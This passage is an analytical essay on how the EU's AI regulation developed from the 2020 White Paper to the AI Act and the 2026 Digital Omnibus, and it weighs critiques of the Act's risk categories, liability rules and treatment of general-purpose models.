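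In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, the European Commission described respondents to the consultation as "largely supportive of regulatory intervention". That is fair if intervention includes amendments to existing law, but it overstates support for a new AI law, which fewer than half of respondents wanted. The description also leaves out that the Commission had by then abandoned the definition of high risk on which it had consulted them.

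### Four systems under the three texts

A CV-screening tool that ranks job applicants would have been high-risk under the White Paper in any sector, because recruitment was one of the exceptions to the two-part test. Both later texts list recruitment in point 4 of Annex III. The Article 6(3) exemption would not apply, because ranking applicants involves profiling them. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format might be exempt as a narrow procedural task. The provider of the ranking tool can assess its own compliance. Under Article 86 of the adopted Act, a rejected applicant or anyone else significantly affected by a decision based on such a system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. The White Paper did not propose this right.

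The White Paper left open whether credit scoring would count as high-risk, because its unfinished list of sectors did not mention finance. The 2021 proposal classified credit scoring of individuals as high-risk in point 5 of Annex III, except for systems that small providers built for their own use. The adopted Act removed that exception and added one for systems that detect financial fraud. It also requires a bank that uses a credit-scoring system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

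The White Paper treated live facial recognition by police as high-risk but proposed no ban. The 2021 proposal banned it in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious cases. Police needed authorisation from a court or independent authority for each use, but in urgent cases they could start before obtaining it.

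The adopted Act kept this structure but cut the list of crimes from 32 categories to 16 and required that the crime carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three. Police must also assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system, and its use is lawful only if the member state has passed a law permitting it. The ban does not cover use by private companies or searches of recorded footage, which remain high-risk and subject to data protection law.

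The general-purpose chatbot is the hardest to classify under the White Paper, because it has no fixed sector or use. Under the 2021 proposal, its provider would have had to tell people they were talking to a machine. The chatbot would have been high-risk only if the provider intended it for a use listed in Annex III.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Council and Parliament were still working on the law. The adopted Act regulates both such chatbots and the models they run on. Under Article 53, a model's provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their providers must also test for and reduce serious risks,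 report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. An employer that repurposes a chatbot to screen CVs can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

### The liability proposals

The White Paper had treated liability together with safety, but the European Commission later split them. It intended the AI Act to prevent harm and planned a separate initiative, for late 2021 or early 2022, to compensate people when prevention failed. In September 2022 it proposed a revised Product Liability Directive and a new AI Liability Directive.

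The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It confirms that software, including AI systems, is a product, which had been in doubt, and makes manufacturers liable for defects that their updates cause. To help victims prove their claims, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

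The AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect an agreement, and it did so later that year.

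The withdrawal matters most for harm other than injury, property damage or loss of data. A job applicant who suspects discrimination by a CV-screening tool cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive and must rely on discrimination law, data protection law and national liability rules. The Commission also never proposed the strict liability for operators of dangerous AI that the White Paper had mentioned.

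### The Digital Omnibus and the rules in December 2026

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would follow to comply were not ready. In 2021 the European Commission assumed a large set would be available within three to four years. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Many member states had also been slow to set up their authorities.

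The Commission therefore proposed amendments on 19 November 2025, as part of what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes as a broader package of digital legislation. It wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in case these were late. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date. The timetable is now:

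| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties and most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
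| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

In December 2026, the ban on live facial recognition by police applies, with its exceptions, as do the rules for general-purpose models. Chatbot providers must tell people that they are dealing with a machine. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty. But the CV-screening tool and the credit-scoring system do not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, nearly seven years after the White Paper proposed the first version of them.

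Some systems may never have to meet the requirements. A provider that lawfully put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Providers that update their systems often may not be able to rely on this exemption for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

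The Omnibus narrowed the product route. AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For uses in Annex III, the Article 6(3) exemption remains. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems, but the final text kept it in a shorter form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons in the database, although authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

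Other amendments added two bans, one on AI that generates child sexual abuse material and one on AI that generates realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply to providers that intend this use, and to those that fail to take reasonable precautions when it is foreseeable. The amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of many AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or group. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines, powers that the White Paper had envisaged only for national authorities.

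## How critics and scholars have judged the change

### The objections of 2020

Many critics of the White Paper objected to its definition of high risk, whether they thought the proposal would regulate too much or too little. The Scottish Government pointed out in its response, *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, that a developer might have a system assessed in a low-risk sector and then move it to a riskier one, perhaps through a software update. Article 25 of the AI Act largely meets this objection by placing a provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. However, the rule does not cover dangerous uses that are missing from the Act's high-risk lists.

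The Scottish Government also disputed the Commission's treatment of hospital appointment scheduling as low-risk, arguing that a system that gave a patient the wrong priority could delay life-saving treatment. The Institute of International and European Affairs (IIEA) in Dublin made the same point about critically ill patients. It added that delivery software for cosmetics could cause serious harm if a customer with a rare skin allergy received the wrong product. Annex III of the AI Act now lists systems that prioritise emergency patients, but not ordinary appointment booking. The cosmetics example remains outside the high-risk category, and it is hard to see how a law could include it without including most logistics software.

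Michael Kratsios, then chief technology officer of the United States, objected to having only two risk classes. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, he said the day after publication that the approach "clumsily attempts to bucket" AI technologies, and that the US preferred a "spectrum of sorts". The IIEA thought that medium-risk systems would suffer most, because they would face either all of the new rules or none. The AI Act added bans above the high-risk category and disclosure duties below it. However, the main requirements in Articles 8–15 still apply to a system in full or not at all, so the Act only partly meets the objection.

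The Scottish Government had suggested applying the same principles to all AI and varying how strictly each system had to meet them. The Act does something similar within the high-risk category, where human oversight must be "commensurate with the risks". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *European Commission's Whitepaper on AI 2020* (2020) went further and called for similar compulsory requirements at every level of risk. Its example was Google's photo-labelling software, which seemed harmless until it labelled two Black people as gorillas. The EU rejected this approach, and the Act sets no mandatory requirements for the training data of such software.

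Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann of the Centre for European Policy (cep) considered the risk-based approach proportionate but the definition of high risk too vague. They argued that a use should not be high-risk merely because it had some legal effect, and asked when a risk became "significant" and who would decide. Under the Act, the provider decides, and authorities can overrule that decision. The lists in the annexes also make the high-risk category much clearer. But the Article 6(3) exemption still uses the word "significant", and its four conditions narrow the meaning without setting a threshold.

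Another objection concerned harm to society as a whole. The IIEA cited Frederike Kaltheuner of the Mozilla Foundation and Corinne Cath-Speth of the Alan Turing Institute, who warned that the proposal missed many uses of AI with "far-reaching societal consequences". The IIEA's own examples were content moderation and targeted advertising on social media. The Act classes AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, but not the systems that choose what people see on social media. The EU regulates large platforms mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act of 2022.

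Rights groups wanted outright bans, above all on facial recognition in public places. The White Paper proposed none. The amended Act contains ten, but its ban on live facial recognition applies only to law enforcement and has exceptions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute also recommended banning facial recognition, but in the questionnaire it chose the milder answer that nobody should use such systems in public places until EU rules existed. The 28% of respondents who chose a ban may therefore not include everyone who wanted one.

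### What the risk levels are for

Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, argues that the risk categories in the 2021 proposal mainly keep the law proportionate to its aims, as the EU treaties require, although the Commission presented them as a way to manage risk. The proposal defined AI so broadly that rules for all AI would have burdened a great deal of useful software. The categories kept most of that software outside the strict rules.

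Mahler was writing about the 2021 proposal, but his argument also applies to the White Paper. The Commission justified the two-part test by saying that intervention should be focused and proportionate, but it offered no method for measuring risk. Later amendments also support his argument. Parliament and the Council narrowed the definition of AI and still added the Article 6(3) exemption, which removes more systems from the high-risk category.

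Regine Paul, a political scientist at the University of Bergen, explains the risk-based approach as market-making. She argues that the EU sorted AI by risk as part of an effort to build a common European market that could compete with the United States and China. She drew on policy documents and interviews with experts from the Commission and the High-Level Expert Group, according to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU's landmark AI Act*.

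Paul can draw on much of the White Paper, which argued that trust would speed up adoption and that national rules would split the single market. But official documents are weak evidence of motive, because the EU has no general power to harmonise the protection of fundamental rights. The Commission had to base much of the AI Act on the EU's power over the internal market, so it would have needed to write about trade barriers even if its officials cared mostly about rights. Paul's interviews are therefore her more important evidence.

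### Ebers's critique

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, supports risk-based regulation but thinks important provisions of the Act are not risk-based. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he acknowledges support from CCIA Europe, the industry association that opposed strict liability in the consultation. Some of his arguments are stronger than others, and readers can check most of them against the text of the Act.

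His best argument is against the closed list of high-risk uses. A tool that finds duplicate records can fall under Annex III because of where people use it, and the provider must then document why it should be exempt. But an AI system in healthcare that does not legally count as a medical device may escape the high-risk rules even if it endangers patients. Critics had made much the same complaint about the White Paper's sectors. The complaint also appears outside work with industry support. Yadav (2025), in *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, a paper for the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, criticises the Act's rigid categories.

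Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories and calls them largely arbitrary and the result of political compromise. He says that no EU document explains how the Commission chose the areas in Annex III. He overstates this, because the impact assessment describes how the Commission screened possible uses. But the screening relied heavily on judgement, and Parliament and the Council gave little justification for many of their additions.

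Critics also complain that the Act does not weigh risks against benefits. Some medical AI is more accurate than simpler software but harder to explain. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer show that the benefits outweigh such a risk, but the AI Act does not clearly allow this. The IIEA raised a similar problem in 2020, when it asked how the law would judge systems that make mistakes but are safer than people. The Commission must consider benefits when it adds uses to Annex III, but this does not resolve the objection.

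This argument is hard to reconcile with another of Ebers's points, that a risk-based law is a poor way to protect fundamental rights. He argues that an action either violates a right or does not, and that calculations for society as a whole can hide severe harm to individuals. If so, giving benefits more weight could make the problem worse. A hiring tool is no less discriminatory because it saves employers a lot of money. His two arguments are compatible only if the weighing is limited to safety risks and rights are protected by other rules.

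He also objects that the definition of AI covers almost all software, though a recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. His complaint about overlapping laws is stronger. For example, the Act and the EU's machinery rules have different detailed requirements for human oversight and for recording data. The Digital Omnibus has since moved machinery out of the Act's main regime.

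Ebers thinks the EU can fix much of this without replacing the Act. The Commission can issue guidelines, revise Annex III based on evidence and treat benefits as a separate criterion. It can also apply the requirements less strictly to predictable software than to machine learning. He accepts that guidelines are not enough where two laws contradict each other, and that the EU must then amend the older sectoral laws.

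The best reply to him is the Commission's own reason for rejecting general criteria without a list, which was that companies need to know in advance whether the rules apply to them. A list will always include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, but a company can read it before building anything. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) takes a more favourable view than Ebers and reads the Act as imposing stricter controls where the risk is more severe, as with biometric identification and critical infrastructure. If Mahler is right that the categories exist mainly to limit the law's reach, they can serve that purpose without measuring risk precisely.

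### Competitiveness

Patrick Glauner, an AI researcher at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, gave evidence on the 2021 proposal to German and French parliamentary committees in May 2021. Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, criticises the White Paper for never mentioning China and for planning investments that were negligible compared with Chinese spending. The White Paper did compare European investment with that of North America and Asia, but did not examine what the leading countries were doing differently.

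Glauner thought that existing laws were mostly sufficient and that the proposal would make safety-critical AI, such as assistance systems in healthcare, almost impossible to develop in the EU. He expected large American and Chinese companies to benefit because they could afford to comply, as he thought they already had from EU data protection law. Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann had argued in 2020 that European start-ups were also at a disadvantage, because they must comply with EU rules from the beginning, while American ones can grow at home first. They still supported strict rules for high-risk systems, since limiting the rules to those systems would reduce the damage.

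Glauner objected that the proposal's definition of AI included statistical methods, so software that merely calculated an average would count as AI. The adopted Act dropped the list of methods, so this objection no longer applies. He also wanted more regulation of social networks, and regretted that the Commission had removed provisions on them that were in earlier drafts.

Supporters of regulation argue that Europe can have both rules and innovation. *Regulate or stagnate*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, accepts that overregulation holds back innovation in general but blames the AI market's problems on a patchwork of different rules. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points to medicines and aviation, where strict rules often encouraged progress. These examples show that an industry can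 advance under heavy regulation, but not that the AI Act's particular rules will help. Common rules within the EU also do nothing to close the gap in investment.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports an expert survey on the Act's future and its effect on innovation. Of the 203 specialists invited in 2024, 29 answered over two rounds. Ten of the 22 first-round respondents thought it unlikely that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and drive companies and investors away, four thought it likely, and eight were neutral. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so these answers are weak evidence of how businesses will behave.

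The panel's views on enforcement are more useful, because it included officials and researchers who knew the law well. Twelve of 18 panellists said that giving the authorities sufficient resources was very important to keeping the Act up to date, while only three said the same of the risk-based approach. About four in five opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, including through standards and conformity assessments. Their view was closer to the White Paper, which preferred outside assessors, than to the Act, which lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own systems.

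The requirements for high-risk uses do not apply until December 2027, so neither side can yet point to measured effects on investment, prices or the number of new products.

### Whether the consultation influenced the law

In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (2023), Grozdanovski and De Cooman, two legal scholars from the University of Liège, compared the consultation responses with the 2021 proposal and concluded that the evidence had little influence. They found a consensus for sector-specific rules in the written comments, yet the Commission proposed one law for all sectors. They also criticised the questionnaire for asking people to endorse the White Paper's definition of high risk instead of inviting their own. To them, the Commission seemed to want confirmation of a plan it had already made.

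The Commission later abandoned the definition's two-part test, which counts against this suspicion. Most of those who answered the question had supported the test, and by Grozdanovski and De Cooman's figures only about 55 of 1,216 respondents disagreed with it outright. The change fits the position papers better than these answers, since an unclear definition was the most common complaint in the papers. Grozdanovski and De Cooman could not rule out influence from the position papers, or from the external study and closed expert workshops that the Commission also used, because they did not have access to that material.

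Ebers criticises the Commission both for relying heavily on the consultation and for departing from its results. The two criticisms are compatible because the Commission could cite the consultation as evidence and still choose which answers to follow.

Where the law matches the consultation answers, the cause is uncertain. Respondents strongly supported the requirements for high-risk systems, but most of those requirements came from the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, which preceded the consultation. Many respondents also worried about AI in recruitment and biometric identification, which the White Paper had already singled out. According to Ide-Kostic (2024), in *Developing the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament was also actively preparing for AI legislation around the time of the White Paper. In October 2020 it proposed a list of high-risk uses that included grading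 students and granting loans. The White Paper had not given either as an example of a high-risk use, but both appeared in Annex III six months later.

The Commission dropped the voluntary label despite broad support, partly because it might be confused with the CE mark. The Scottish Government had raised this concern in 2020.

Article 10(5) is the best candidate for direct influence, because it addressed the conflict between bias checks and data protection law that companies had raised in their position papers. But the Commission could also have learned of the conflict from legal scholars, who had been writing about discrimination by algorithms for years.

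### General-purpose AI models

Because the White Paper and the 2021 proposal both classified AI by its use, neither could address general-purpose models in much depth. The Commission had some warning of such models in May 2020, while the consultation was open, when OpenAI published its description of GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks without separate training for each.

Two of the 2020 respondents partly anticipated the problem. Both saw that assessing one intended use might miss what happened later, though neither proposed separate rules for models. The Scottish Government's concern about repurposed systems extended to applications with several uses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned that people could combine simple, seemingly harmless modules into complex systems with unknown effects.

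Parliament and the Council eventually added a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models. One of the experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues said that the original risk-based logic "couldn't handle general-purpose AI models well" but that the final text dealt with them somewhat separately. Seven of 21 experts thought the approach was likely to prove future-proof as general-purpose systems became more capable, five thought this unlikely and nine were neutral.

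Ebers says the new chapter contradicts the risk-based approach. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, although smaller models can be just as dangerous and the risk also depends on how people use a model. He adds that France and Germany lobbied successfully to keep their companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below the threshold. These are good reasons to revise the threshold, and the Commission can do so without a new law.

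The reasons for regulating uses of AI are weaker as reasons for regulating only the uses. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's model cannot inspect all the training data or correct a fault in the model, but the model's developer can. The White Paper's principle that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk therefore supports regulating the developer too. Nobody turned that principle into duties for developers of general-purpose models until the negotiations on the Act.
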